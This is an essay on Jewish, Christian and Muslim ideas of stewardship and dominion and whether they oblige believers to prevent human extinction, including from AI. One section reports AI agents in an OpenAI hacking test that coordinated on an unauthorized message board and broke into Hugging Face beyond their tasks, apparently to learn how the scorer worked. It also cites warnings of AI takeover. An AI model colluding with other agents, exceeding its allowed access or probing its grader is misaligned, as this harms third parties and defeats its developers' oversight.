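# Stewardship, Dominion and the Duty to Prevent Human Catastrophe

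## The question and its terms

Judaism, Christianity and Islam all teach that the world belongs to God and that humans look after it on God's behalf. Believers have drawn many duties from this teaching, such as giving money to the poor and protecting rivers and forests. Nuclear weapons, climate change and now artificial intelligence have raised the larger question of whether humans, if God has entrusted the world to them, must also protect it and themselves from catastrophes they cause, including the end of humanity.

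The teaching alone does not settle the question. A farmer who manages land for an absent owner clearly has to keep the soil fertile, but it is less clear that he owes it to the owner to stay alive, or that he must give up a profitable crop because a neighbour sees a one-in-ten chance that it will poison the valley.

Stewardship is the belief that God owns the world and that humans manage it on God's behalf and must answer to God for it. This accountability matters as much as the management, because it distinguishes a steward from an owner. Churches also use the word for raising and spending money, since they hold that wealth too belongs to God, but the wider sense is more relevant to catastrophe. Jews and Christians find this wider idea in the Hebrew Bible. Muslim writers draw a similar idea from the Qur'an, where God announces that he will place on earth a *khalifa*, a deputy or successor.

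Dominion is the rule over other creatures that God gives to humans in Genesis 1:26-28. In the King James translation of verse 28, God tells the first humans to "replenish the earth, and subdue it" and to "have dominion" over the fish, the birds and every living thing that moves. In Genesis 2:15, God puts the man in the garden of Eden "to dress it and to keep it". In English, the first command sounds like conquest and the second like gardening, and scholars still argue over the Hebrew verbs behind both. The historian Lynn White made the debate famous in 1967 by blaming Christian ideas of human mastery for the ecological crisis. According to Schaefer in *Ecological Ethics*, theologians answered that "dominion" and "subdue" together convey a responsibility to God for maintaining an orderly and valued creation. Many of them had long held that God's dominion is absolute and that human dominion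 is limited.

Stewardship is therefore one of several interpretations of dominion. Some readers have taken dominion as permission to use nature and technology without limits set by nature's own good (the mastery reading). Others place humans within a community of creatures rather than over it as managers (the kinship reading). Some who like the image of the steward still find it too cautious. The Catholic bishops of the United States adopted it in 1992 but, as Schaefer notes, added the image of the human as "co-creator" to include human ingenuity and participation in the world's continuing development.

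The dominion mandate is the command in Genesis 1:28 to fill and subdue the earth, read as a standing order to develop the world. Theologians in the Reformed tradition, which descends from John Calvin, call it the creation or cultural mandate. A believer who accepts it can count making a bridge, a symphony or a computer as obedience to God. Creation care is the name evangelicals gave to environmental protection as a religious duty, and it is best known from their climate campaign. People who use the term usually have species, air, water and the poor in mind. They have seldom had to say whether God also wants the human race preserved.

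An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future possibilities. A civilizational catastrophe is a collapse of organized society across the world, whether or not humanity survives or recovers. A nuclear war that killed billions and left scattered survivors would be a civilizational catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if the survivors died out or could never rebuild. Humanity could also lose its future without any collapse, for example if people went on living in orderly cities under a power they could never remove.

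This difference affects what a steward might owe. Anyone who thinks God asks humans to prevent suffering and ruin has reason to fear a collapse. A believer has reason to fear extinction beyond the deaths it would involve only if they think humanity's continued existence is part of what God entrusted to humans.

### The dominion mandate and dominionism

The dominion mandate is distinct from dominionism, the political programme of Christian rule over society, though dominionists appeal to the same verse. One dominionist group, the Christian reconstructionists, follows R. J. Rushdoony, an American Calvinist who taught in the 1960s and 1970s that modern societies should live under the laws of ancient Israel. Few Christians have accepted the full scheme. A looser and more popular version of dominionism is the Seven Mountain Mandate. Its founders, Bill Bright and Loren Cunningham, claimed that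 God told them both in 1975 to reclaim religion, family, education, government, media, the arts and business. According to EBSCO's *Seven Mountain Mandate*, adherents cite Genesis 1:28 for the command to rule and the Book of Revelation for the seven mountains.

Dominionism and the dominion mandate differ over who is to rule and over what. In Genesis, God gives all humans rule over fish, birds and other animals, long before Israel or the church exists. Dominionists apply this to Christians ruling over social institutions. Other Christians object to that reading. The Christian Post's *The mistake of the 'dominion mandate' in the Church*, an opinion piece, rejects using the Genesis verse to justify top-down control of society, though it grants that there is arguably a case for cultural influence. An engineer who believes that God wants humans to develop technology holds some form of the dominion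 mandate but need not want a Christian government.

### Evangelicals, mainline Protestants and Catholics

Much of the public argument about creation care has taken place among Christians in the United States, and evangelicals have been on both sides of it. Evangelicals are Protestants of many denominations who share a set of convictions. *What is an Evangelical?*, from the National Association of Evangelicals, borrows the historian David Bebbington's summary of them. Evangelicals believe that a person's life needs to change through a "born-again" experience, treat the Bible as the ultimate authority, express their faith through missions and social reform, and stress that Jesus's death on the cross makes redemption possible. For surveys, the association and LifeWay Research devised a stricter test that counts people as evangelical only if they strongly agree with four statements, one of which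 is that only those who trust in Jesus Christ alone receive eternal salvation.

Mainline Protestants belong to denominations such as the United Methodist Church. According to *Religious identity*, a chapter of a large Pew Research Center survey (Smith, Cooperman and colleagues, 2025), mainline churches tend to take a less exclusive view of salvation and to emphasize social reform. Evangelical churches, by contrast, emphasize bringing others to the faith and began in movements that separated from established religious institutions. The survey classifies historically Black Protestant churches as a separate tradition, shaped by slavery and segregation.

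Catholics differ from both in belonging to one worldwide church, for which a pope can set out teaching on climate or AI. Nobody can do that for evangelicals. The National Association of Evangelicals alone brings together 40 denominations, and evangelicals try to settle public questions through statements, petitions and rival organizations. Because of how evangelicals view the Bible, anyone making an evangelical case for guarding against catastrophe also has to persuade people that scripture requires it, whereas a Catholic case can also rest on earlier papal teaching.

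Smith and colleagues report that evangelicals make up 23% of American adults, Catholics 19%, mainline Protestants 11% and members of historically Black Protestant churches 5%. The mainline share was 18% in 2007. Jews are about 2% of adults and Muslims about 1%, according to the survey's summary, Pew Research Center's *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off* (2025). These sizes depend heavily on definitions. PRRI, another polling organization, reported that white evangelicals and white mainline Protestants each made up 13% of Americans in 2025. Its figure for white mainline Protestants alone is higher than Pew's for mainline Protestants of every race, so the two organizations must classify Protestants differently. Claims about what "evangelicals" think of climate or AI are therefore unclear unless the definition is clear.

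### The danger from AI in late 2026

The danger is that humans lose control of AI systems that pursue their own goals. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skill at the AI company OpenAI, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, despite recognizing that it was outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have acted mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. This was far from a bid for power, but it shows hundreds of agents cooperating against limits that their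 developer had set. On 9 November Paul Christiano, who co-invented the training of AI on human ratings and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he meant a situation in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth as humans do now, and in which a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one who tried to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who hosts the lectures, told the same audience that superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at virtually all mental tasks, is closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

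### From trust to action in five steps

The argument that stewardship obliges believers to guard against such a disaster runs as follows:

1. Humans hold the earth in trust from God.
2. The trust covers humanity's own survival.
3. Uncertain risks count, so a steward may have to act before anyone has proved the danger.
4. Advanced AI is such a risk.
5. Believers can and should act on it.

The conclusion follows only if every step holds, and people who agree on one step often disagree on the next. If a step fails, so does the claim that the duty to prevent catastrophe comes with the steward's office. A failed step would not show that AI is safe, or that believers may ignore it. The commandment against killing or love of neighbour could still give them a duty to prevent catastrophe, as ordinary morality could for people with no religion.

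The belief that humans hold the earth in trust has the widest support, at least in general terms. People disagree about how much the trust permits. Genesis has language for both keeping a garden and subduing a wilderness, which are different instructions for a steward.

Fewer people have considered whether the trust includes humanity's survival. A steward normally looks after someone else's property, but on this view humans are part of the world they manage for God. One can argue that they must preserve themselves because a trust cannot continue without a trustee, or reply that God alone decides how long the human race lasts. Christiano's account of a takeover complicates the matter because it includes a case in which people survive but lose their self-determination. Humans who no longer decide what happens on Earth could hardly manage it for God, even if they all survived.

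There is no record of past AI takeovers from which to calculate the odds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano told an interviewer in November that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. For the next three years, Christiano spoke of something like a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that his median date for AI capable of taking over the world was 2038, without ruling out its arrival within nine months. A steward has to decide how to act on these informed judgements. Under a precautionary rule, a possible grave and irreversible harm justifies restraint before anyone proves the harm. Under a cost-benefit rule, restraint makes sense only if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs.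 A believer who fully accepts Christiano's numbers could therefore reach opposite conclusions under the two rules.

Not everyone who fears nuclear war or a ruined climate considers AI a comparable danger. Some doubt that AI will ever be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Others accept that it might, but argue that AI could also cure diseases and relieve poverty, so holding it back would itself be a failure to use what God has given.

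A believer who grants all of this still needs something to do. Christiano proposes that AI developers stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which could take six to twelve months. Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board, and admitted that few people share this view, but said a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic agreed to one. Most believers work at neither company, though they can vote, petition, preach, invest and choose their jobs. Whether any of that would change what the companies do is a practical question that believers cannot settle by interpreting Genesis.

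## What Genesis commands and what a steward owes

### Four Hebrew verbs

The disputed Hebrew verbs are *kabash* (subdue) and *radah* (rule) in the first creation story, in Genesis 1, and *abad* (work) and *shamar* (keep) in the second, in Genesis 2. Readers disagree about dominion largely because they disagree about which pair should guide the interpretation of the other.

*Kabash* has the most violent uses. In *Two Ecologically Debatable Imperatives in the Bible*, Vidović and Antunović (2024) find that Jeremiah uses it for enslaving fellow Hebrews and that in Esther it refers to a rape. It is milder when the object is land. The biblical scholar Richard Bauckham points out in *Bible and Ecology* (2010) that the Israelites who subdue Canaan fight its inhabitants but only occupy the land itself. He thinks subduing the earth in Genesis 1 means farming it, because humans can fill the land only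 if they make it yield more food than it would by itself.

*Radah* is a word for the rule of kings and masters. According to CASE's *To 'rule over' and 'subdue' the creation*, it does not in itself imply despotism, because Hebrew writers add *perek* ("harshness") when they mean that, and *perek* does not appear in Genesis 1. Bible Odyssey's *The Meaning of Dominion* translates the verb and its preposition as "skilled mastery among" the creatures, arguing that the preposition seldom means "over". That translation seems too gentle, because the same verb and preposition appear in Leviticus 25:43, a law about how a master treats an Israelite servant, and the master is plainly over the servant. The absence of *perek* shows only that *radah* can be kind, not that it must be.

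CEFAW's *Genesis 1.28 'subdue' and 'dominion'*, an annotated reading list, quotes the biblical scholar J. W. Rogerson's view that only the surrounding story can soften these verbs. The story does soften them, because right after the command God gives plants as food to both humans and animals, and nobody may eat meat until after the Flood. Bauckham argues that God tells humans what the animals are to eat so that humans know they must leave enough for them. Vidović and Antunović report Norbert Lohfink's argument that the two verbs are part of a blessing and are not commands. God has already told the fish to be fruitful and fill the seas, and nobody reads that as an order. If Lohfink is right, the dominion mandate loses some of its force, since a blessing gives people permission and help to do something without requiring them to do as much of it as possible.

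The verbs of Genesis 2 are gentler. Some recent interpreters translate *abad* as "serve", making the man the garden's servant. Bauckham would probably like this to be true, but he rejects it because the verb means "serve" when its object is a person and "cultivate" when its object is soil. *Shamar* means to keep, preserve or guard. Genesis uses it again when God posts the cherubim with a flaming sword to guard the way to the tree of life, and when Cain asks whether he is his brother's keeper. Of the four verbs, it comes closest to a duty to protect something from danger, though God asks the man to guard only a garden.

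### The king's representative

God creates humans in his own image after announcing that they will rule and before telling them to do so. The Hebrew word for "image", *tselem*, often means a statue. Vidović and Antunović connect the passage with the exile in Babylon, where Judeans who had lost their temple lived among the statues of other gods. The writer of Genesis responded that the God of Israel also has images on earth, namely every man and woman.

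Ancient Near Eastern texts also call kings the images of gods, meaning that a king represents the god and acts with the god's authority. If Genesis uses the phrase in the same sense, "image of God" is the title of an office more than a description of human intelligence or the soul. Mark Brett, whom CEFAW's list quotes, thinks Genesis undermines kings by giving everyone a role otherwise held mainly by kings.

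A representative has real power, but receives it from someone else and should use it as that person would. Bauckham compares this role to that of the king whom Deuteronomy allows Israel to appoint, who must remain a brother to his subjects and may not accumulate the usual trappings of royalty. But ancient kings also conquered and taxed, so calling humans royal does not by itself imply that they should rule gently. J. Richard Middleton, whose *The Liberating Image* is a standard defence of the royal reading, concedes in a passage on CEFAW's list that Genesis 1 does not explicitly require humans to use their power responsibly. He thinks this requirement can reasonably be inferred from how God uses power in the same chapter.

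### Mastery

The mastery reading takes the verbs of Genesis 1 in their strongest sense. The medieval rabbi Nahmanides, whom CEFAW's list also quotes, wrote that God gave humans power to do as they wished with the animals, "to build up and to tear down". People in the ancient world had good reason to want such power, since wild animals could kill them. According to a University of Exeter guide to the debate, it is doubtful that anyone can settle objectively whether the text means exploitation or responsible care.

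Hart, in *Genesis 1:1-2:3 as a Prologue*, quotes the Old Testament scholar H. W. Wolff, who reasoned that if God made the earth, the beasts and the stars, then none of them is divine or off limits, and humans can mould them all. This is probably the best case for human mastery of nature, but a thing can have value of its own without being a god, and God calls the light, the land and the sea creatures good before any human exists to use them.

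Lynn White's charge against Christianity assumed that Christians had long held something like the mastery reading. He argued in *The Historical Roots of Our Ecologic Crisis* (1967) that humans gained their dangerous power over nature only around 1850, when the West joined science to technology, but that the attitude behind it was much older. By the late seventh century, some northern European peasants had a plough so heavy it needed eight oxen. Families pooled their animals and began dividing the land by what each had contributed to the team instead of what each needed to eat. Illustrated calendars had shown the months as passive figures, but shortly before 830 they began to show men ploughing, felling trees and butchering pigs.

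White thought religion explained the change. Christians taught that God had planned the whole of creation for human benefit. They also stamped out the belief that every tree, spring and hill had a guardian spirit which people had to placate before they cut, dammed or mined. Scientists up to and including Newton described their work as a way of understanding God's mind. He concluded that Christianity bore "a huge burden of guilt", and that more science and technology would not end the crisis until people found a new religion or rethought the old one. White, a churchgoer, proposed Francis of Assisi as the patron saint of ecologists.

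White also supplied some of the best evidence against a simple version of this thesis. The Greek-speaking Christians of the East read the same Genesis and, by his account, produced no marked technical innovation after the late seventh century. He attributed the difference to Western Christians' emphasis on right conduct over right thinking. If he was right, the biblical text alone cannot have been enough to produce an exploitative society. White also read the text loosely. Schaefer notes that White ran the two creation stories together and wrote "dominance" where Genesis has "dominion".

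Historians have tried to date the mastery reading more exactly. Peter Harrison's *Subduing the Earth* (1999) ties it to early modern science. Puno's *Fill the Earth and Subdue It* similarly finds that early interpreters took "subdue" and "have dominion" symbolically, whereas early modern ones used the words to support exploiting nature, hoping to restore a harmony that sin had broken. Bauckham says that medieval Christians took the verse to cover things they already did, such as farming, hunting, building and mining, and did not think it set humanity a project.

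According to Bauckham's lecture *Reading the Bible in the Context of the Ecological Threats*, the English philosopher of science Francis Bacon turned human dominion into a project in the early seventeenth century. Bacon believed that Adam and Eve lost both their innocence and their command over creation when they disobeyed God. He held that people could partly recover their innocence in this life through religion, and their command over creation through "arts and science". Generations of researchers would work for the good of humanity by making inventions that changed the course of nature. Bauckham thinks Bacon misread Genesis 1:28 by merging its two verbs, "subdue" and "rule". In his reading, humans subdue the land, much as other creatures live off their surroundings, and rule the animals, and only the ruling has to do with the image of God. Bacon treated the whole verse as a command to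 exploit the earth, and so gave exploitation a dignity that Genesis reserves for ruling the animals.

In *Dominion over nature*, Whybrow defends Bacon by arguing that he meant intellectual mastery, an understanding of nature's laws, and that the idea of dominating nature came from later, secular industrialism. That reading is hard to reconcile with the words of Bacon that the Baptist theologian Benjamin Phillips quotes in *A Creature among Creatures or Lord of Creation?* (2011), where Bacon wants to "conquer and subdue" nature and values knowledge for its "works of utility and power".

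These replies clear Genesis of much of the blame, since people read it for many centuries without finding Bacon's programme there. They are less effective in defending Christianity, because Bacon gave his programme a Christian justification and White's evidence about ploughs and calendars comes from long before Bacon. Phillips defends dominion differently. He argues that humans have abused it because they are sinful, and that the remedy is better people, not less dominion. He agrees with Bacon's critics that technology cannot supply the remedy, because the same discoveries that bring benefits also increase the power to destroy.

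### Stewardship and kinship

In his sixteenth-century commentary on Genesis 2:15, Calvin wrote that God gave Adam custody of the garden to show that humans possess things on condition that they use them frugally. Someone who owns a field should eat its yearly fruits without letting the soil suffer, and try to hand it on to posterity as he received it, "or even better cultivated" (English text at CCEL, an online library of Christian classics). Calvin said everyone should regard himself as God's steward in all that he possesses. But he also wrote, on Genesis 1:26, that God made all things so that humans would lack no convenience or necessity. For him, then, a steward could put human needs first, provided that he neither wasted nor neglected what God had given him.

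Matthew Hale, an English judge, extended the idea of stewardship from a person's possessions to the whole earth in *The primitive origination of mankind*, published in 1677. Bauckham names him as the main early advocate of stewardship in this sense. Hale thought nature would run horribly wild without humans, and that God had appointed them to keep it in order.

Phillips argues for this active kind of stewardship from the Bible. In Genesis, Eden is a limited place, with rivers flowing out of it and an entrance that an angel can guard, so most of the earth lies outside it. God tells the man to keep the garden but tells humanity to fill and subdue the earth. Phillips concludes that humans should extend the garden until the whole earth matches its order and abundance. This kind of dominion differs from mastery because humans have the garden as a pattern to follow. Christians who want to build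 AI now make related arguments. The weak point in Phillips's argument is that Genesis contains no command to enlarge the garden.

The kinship reading starts from what humans share with other creatures. God forms the man (*adam*) and then the animals from the same soil (*adamah*). In Genesis 1, God makes humans on the sixth day along with the land animals, and Bauckham sees God's rest on the seventh day as the climax of the week. After the Flood, God makes a covenant with Noah's descendants and with every living creature. *Partnership with Nature According to the Scriptures* adds the closing chapters of Job, where the proper human response to nature is awe. Most of the animals in those chapters are wild and do nothing for humans.

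In White's account, Francis wanted to replace human monarchy with "a democracy of all God's creatures". Bauckham does not go that far. He accepts that God gives humans a special responsibility, but insists that they exercise it as members of a "community of creation". Phillips objects that billions of people cannot live without intervening in nature. This counts against stricter forms of the kinship reading, but not against Bauckham, who himself criticizes environmentalists for glossing over the human right to use the earth.

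Bauckham and Phillips differ more clearly over technology. Both discuss Genesis 4, in which Cain's descendants invent musical instruments and bronze and iron tools. Phillips lists these as gains in beauty and bounty. Bauckham notes that the passage ends with Lamech, the toolmaker's father, boasting of his violent revenge, which metal weapons had made possible. Bauckham still thinks humans may add to creation through culture, just as painting a landscape adds to the world without using up the landscape, but he says they should not replace what God has made.

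### The parts of the steward's office

Ligonier Ministries (2007), a Reformed teaching organization, explains that the ancient steward managed a household he did not own. His role implies an owner, a trustee, beneficiaries, limits on use and a final accounting, and each creates its own duties.

A steward may not destroy what he looks after, though its owner usually may. In Leviticus 25:23 God forbids the Israelites to sell their land permanently, because it is his and they are only his tenants. If the whole earth is God's in the same way, humans have no right to ruin it, even if all of them agree to. They must also find out what God wants. *Stewardship as an Environmental and Economic Ethic*, in Christian Scholar's Review, says that economic and environmental decisions should pursue goals God supports. If God values the creatures he called good, a steward cannot justify wiping out a species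 merely by showing that people profited.

The trustee is humanity as a whole. John Locke rejected the claim that Genesis 1:28 made Adam monarch of the world. He argued that God gave Adam no power over other people and no private dominion over the animals, only a "right in common with all mankind" (Standard Ebooks text). Locke was writing about kings and property, but his argument also applies to catastrophic dangers. If everyone holds the earth in common, no single government or company has the authority to risk all of it, however good it thinks the odds are.

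The beneficiaries of stewardship include people not yet born, as in Calvin's example of the field. They also include the poor and the wild animals, for whom Exodus 23:11 reserves whatever grows on the land every seventh year. A 1991 Church of England report, which Bauckham quotes, adds that the world has an interest in its own survival apart from its value to humans. Even a believer who expects Jesus to return soon has to provide for later generations. Phillips cites James Watt, Ronald Reagan's interior secretary, who told Congress that he did not know how many generations would come before the Lord returned, but that the country had to leave them the resources they needed. A steward therefore must not use everything up. But stewardship does not rank its beneficiaries, so a steward who must choose between cheap power for the poor today and a safer world for their grandchildren needs some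 further principle.

Limits on use appear throughout the law of Moses. The Israelites must rest every seventh day, leave their fields fallow every seventh year and observe a jubilee every fiftieth. Bauckham thinks these laws protect the soil and also keep economic life from taking over everything else. Calvin's farmer observes a similar limit by living on the harvest while preserving the ground that produces it. A steward must therefore be able to stop even when continuing would be profitable, and should avoid any use that makes future use impossible.

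Finally, the steward has to answer for what he did. In Luke 12, Jesus says that a servant who knew his master's wishes and ignored them will receive many blows, and one who did not know them will receive few. So a steward who was warned of a disaster has more to answer for than a steward who was not. He also would not be excused because everyone else was doing the same.

### The servant who buried the money

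The steward's duties described so far favour caution, but the parable of the talents, in Matthew 25, weighs against it. A man going abroad leaves three servants with five talents, two talents and one talent, according to their ability. A talent was worth many years of a labourer's wages. The first two servants trade and double their money. The third, afraid of his master, buries his talent and later returns it untouched. The master calls him wicked and lazy, says he could at least have earned interest from the bankers, gives his talent to the servant who now has ten, and has him thrown out into the darkness.

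The servant in the parable of the talents wastes nothing and returns the full sum, but his master punishes him for leaving the money idle when it could have done some good. A steward therefore has to do more than preserve what he received. Someone who wants to halt a useful technology because it might do harm also has to count the cures and comforts that people would never receive, and the parable implies that fear is not a sufficient excuse for ignoring them.

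But the parable gives little guidance on catastrophe. Nobody in Matthew's version trades and loses, so we don't know how the master would treat a servant who risked all five talents and lost them. The mention of bankers suggests that he would have accepted a modest return at low risk. According to Eusebius, a fourth-century church historian, another gospel had a version in which one servant squandered the money on prostitutes and flute-girls. In that version the master sent that servant to prison and merely rebuked the one who hid his talent. Christians do not treat that gospel as scripture, but its version shows that some early readers thought losing the money was worse than burying it.

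The talents also differ from the earth because a rich man who loses one still has the others. The parable therefore shows that a steward may not refuse every risk, but it leaves open whether he may ever risk the whole estate.

### Objections to the steward

The philosopher Clare Palmer made the best-known attack on the idea of stewardship in a 1992 essay. University of Exeter's *Criticisms of stewardship* quotes her view that claiming a biblical pedigree for it is "at best to oversimplify". Nobody in Genesis calls humanity the steward of creation, though the book does contain stewards. Joseph has one in Egypt, and he himself runs another man's household before Pharaoh puts him in charge of the country's grain. Defenders can reply that a doctrine may be biblical without using a biblical word, and that the Israelites' tenancy in Leviticus has nearly every feature of stewardship. Joseph is even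 a model of a steward preparing for disaster, since he stores grain during seven good years for seven years of famine. However, he knew from Pharaoh's dreams that the famine was coming, while modern stewards have only estimates.

Palmer also objected that stewardship makes God an absentee landlord who has left humans in charge. The image has some basis in scripture, since the master in the parable of the talents does go away. Bauckham shares the worry, and replies that God is constantly at work in the world and humans should care for it within God's own care, not in place of it. This answers the theological objection, but in practice some believers will take God's presence as a reason to expect rescue, whereas the servants in the parable could not expect their master to correct their mistakes while he was abroad.

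A more serious objection is that stewardship overestimates people's ability to manage the earth. Palmer pointed out that a steward has to understand what he controls, and that humans do not understand the earth's ecosystems or atmosphere well enough to predict them. James Lovelock, who proposed that the earth regulates itself like a living organism, thought humans were no better qualified to be its stewards than goats are to be gardeners. In 2010 Bauckham argued that if stewardship means controlling all the earth's processes, humans are not capable of it and only some posthuman successor would be. People who dream of replacing humans with AI could then present their plan as a way to complete the steward's task.

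Bauckham also offers a more modest picture, in which a parent tells a child to tidy a room that is untidy only because the child lives in it. On this view, humans must protect the earth mainly from themselves. Bauckham doubts that this is all Genesis means by dominion, though he admits he finds it very hard to say why the rest of creation should need humans. But the modest picture is enough to support a duty to prevent disasters that humans cause, such as nuclear war or a dangerous machine. A steward need not understand the whole climate to stop damaging it, and his ignorance is a further reason for restraint.

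The idea of stewardship is still vague. Bauckham observes that Hale wanted humans to intervene in nature for its own good, that many environmentalists now want them to leave it alone, and that some enthusiasts for biotechnology read Genesis as a mandate to take control of evolution. All of them can call themselves stewards. Calling humans stewards means that they must answer for what they do with the earth, but believers have to look elsewhere to learn what God wants done with it.

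### Muslim and Jewish counterparts

When God announces in the Qur'an that he will put a *khalifa* on earth, the angels ask whether he will put someone there who will spread corruption and shed blood. Many modern Muslims take the word to mean God's deputy, or vicegerent, while some early commentators took it to mean a successor to the earth's previous inhabitants. The related idea of a trust, *amana*, appears in Qur'an 33:72, where God offers it to the heavens, the earth and the mountains. They refuse it out of fear, and the human being takes it on and proves unjust and ignorant. This is darker than Genesis 1, since the trustee's unfitness is part of the story from the start, and it partly anticipates Palmer's complaint about flattery. Muslim scholars applied these ideas to the environment in *Al-Mizan: A Covenant for the Earth*, launched at the United Nations Environment Assembly in Nairobi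 in February 2024. *Mizan* means "balance", and the title recalls a passage in which God sets up a balance and tells people not to transgress it.

Jewish law has a more definite rule, *bal tashchit* ("do not destroy"). It comes from Deuteronomy 20:19-20, which forbids an army besieging a city to cut down its fruit trees, though soldiers may eat the fruit and use other trees for siege works. The rabbis extended the ban well beyond war. Maimonides, the twelfth-century codifier of Jewish law, applied it to anyone who destructively smashes utensils, tears clothes, wrecks a building, stops up a spring or wastes food. He also allowed people to fell a fruit tree that was damaging other trees or was worth more as timber, so the rule covers only pointless destruction. This makes it easier to apply than a general call to stewardship, but weaker against a danger that people create for some useful purpose.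 A rabbinic commentary on Ecclesiastes is more relevant to catastrophe. In it, God shows Adam the trees of Eden and warns him not to ruin the world, because there will be nobody after him to repair it.

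## From care of the earth to a duty to prevent human extinction

A duty to protect nature does not by itself require that humans survive. A gardener hired to keep plants alive may serve the garden best by leaving if he finds that he is killing them. Some people draw that conclusion about humanity. *It is Good for Us to Be Here* (Kaethler, 2024) quotes the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose volunteers want everyone to stop having children so that other species can recover. It also discusses the philosopher David Benatar, who argues, among other things, that humans harm the world and that their extinction would end the harm.

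A steward's duties do not clearly rule out voluntary human extinction. A steward has to leave enough for later generations, but if everyone alive freely chose to have no children, there would be no later generations to go short. The idea that a trust needs a trustee is not enough to rule it out either, because a trustee's job is to look after the estate, and an owner whose land thrives unattended does not need one. To derive a duty to preserve humanity from the duty to care for the earth, a believer has to show that God wants humans on earth for some reason besides the work they do there.

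Kaethler draws on the theology of Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, to explain why the rest of creation should need humans, which Bauckham found so hard to do. Ratzinger taught that God made everything through Christ and for Christ, and Kaethler concludes that the natural world reaches its proper end with humans and through them. On this view, a forest that outlived the last human would be unfinished, however many species lived in it. This closes the gap, but it depends on beliefs about Christ that Jews and Muslims do not hold.

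### Three arguments from Aquinas

*Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (Riedener, 2021) argues on other grounds, drawn from Thomas Aquinas, that humanity has a very strong duty not to destroy itself. Aquinas was a thirteenth-century theologian whose work still shapes Catholic moral teaching. Riedener sets the Thomist argument beside a better-known one from utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most welfare.

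The utilitarian case multiplies the number of future lives by the change in the probability that they will exist. If humanity survives for another billion years, with 10 billion people alive at any time, each living 100 good years, that period contains 10 million successive lifetimes, and the future holds 10^10 × 10^7 = 10^17 lives. If a measure raises the chance of that future, as against extinction this century, by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, its expected value is 10^9 lives, the same as saving a billion lives for certain. Very few other uses of the same money would do comparable good.

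The result depends on how many people are still to live. If history had only one more hundred-year generation left, the same measure would be worth about a hundred lives, so a Christian who expects Jesus to return soon would find the result unimpressive. The calculation also counts a life that never begins as a loss like a death. Riedener doubts that Christian love works this way, and thinks it has more to do with making people happy than with creating happy people. His own arguments, if they succeed, would apply even if the future were fairly short.

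Riedener begins with humanity's natural purpose. Aquinas believed that God governs the universe by a plan, and that humans can detect their part in it from the inclinations God gave them. Like all things, they are inclined to preserve themselves; like other animals, to mate and raise young; and as rational creatures, to seek the truth about God. Aquinas thought that humans as a group must have children, though no individual has to. If they wiped themselves out, they would fail in this duty together, lose every other earthly good that depends on being alive, and have no second chance. Riedener calls this a total moral failure of the species.

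He thinks this should persuade Christians whatever they believe about contraception or homosexuality, though he admits that some Christians in the past would have disagreed. Paul seems to have wished that everyone were celibate, and the Cathars, a medieval sect, thought reproduction evil. Augustine is a harder case, because Aquinas relied on him so heavily. When people objected that the human race would die out if everyone gave up sex, Augustine answered that he wished everyone would, provided they did it out of love, because the City of God would fill up and the world would end sooner. He was imagining a world of saints, not a nuclear war, but he plainly did not think God requires the species to continue for as long as it can. The argument is therefore safer if it forbids ending humanity through crime or carelessness than if it commands us to keep humanity going indefinitely.

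The next argument concerns pride, which Aquinas considered the gravest sin because a proud person refuses the limits God has set. One of those limits is that decisions about life and death belong to God. Riedener points out that in most scenarios of self-caused extinction, humans fall victim to something they made and could not control, such as nuclear weapons, engineered germs or AI. Such an extinction would show that humans had overrated their own mastery, and it would amount to a decision about life and death on an enormous scale.

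The charge that we overrate our mastery fits AI well. The charge about life and death is weaker where it concerns people who would never be born, because it relies on a similarity between preventing someone's existence and killing them. Riedener presents this comparison as his own extension of Aquinas. As far as he can see, Aquinas never discussed birth control in these terms, although the Catholic Church later did. A Protestant who uses contraception with a clear conscience could accept the part about mastery and reject the rest.

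The last argument is about the image of God. Aquinas held that humans alone, among creatures with bodies, have an intellect that can know God, and that this makes them God's image. For him, a world of flourishing societies therefore differs in kind from a world containing one contented lizard, whereas a utilitarian sees only a difference in degree. Riedener's argument does not depend on Aquinas's further belief that animals exist for human use, which Riedener hopes many Christians will reject. The argument is the most direct reply to the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, because it implies that a world without humans would have lost something that no number of recovered species could replace.

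### What stewardship adds

None of these arguments depends on humans being stewards. The argument from humanity's natural end requires a God who gives creatures purposes, but it would also work for a species responsible only for itself. The argument from the image of God, as Aquinas understands the image, rests on what humans are rather than on any job they do. The argument from pride comes closest to stewardship, because someone who uses power borrowed from an owner to settle matters the owner reserved for himself has abused a trust. But its essential premise is God's authority over life, which Christians who dislike the steward metaphor can also accept.

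Riedener thinks much of his case would hold even without God. An atheist could believe that humans have a proper role and proper limits, and that the universe would lose something of special value if they disappeared.

The trust covers humanity's own survival if the believer adds that humans are among the valuable things God has placed in human care. The trust alone does not establish this, since a steward responsible only for the rest of nature could fulfil his duty by letting humanity die out. Once humans are included, stewardship makes the duty to protect them stricter, because a steward must answer for what he loses and has no right to gamble with it.

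### Will God let it happen?

Aquinas also taught that God knows everything, can do anything possible and loves all that exists. A believer might conclude that such a God will not let humanity die out, but Riedener sees no reason why this faith should excuse carelessness about extinction. Christians believe that God governs what happens on the roads, yet they stop at red lights and check their brakes as carefully as everyone else. Their faith may comfort them after a crash, but it does not excuse bad driving. Riedener also considers the milder view that Christians may give up some control, but he doubts that many would check their brakes half as often as atheists do.

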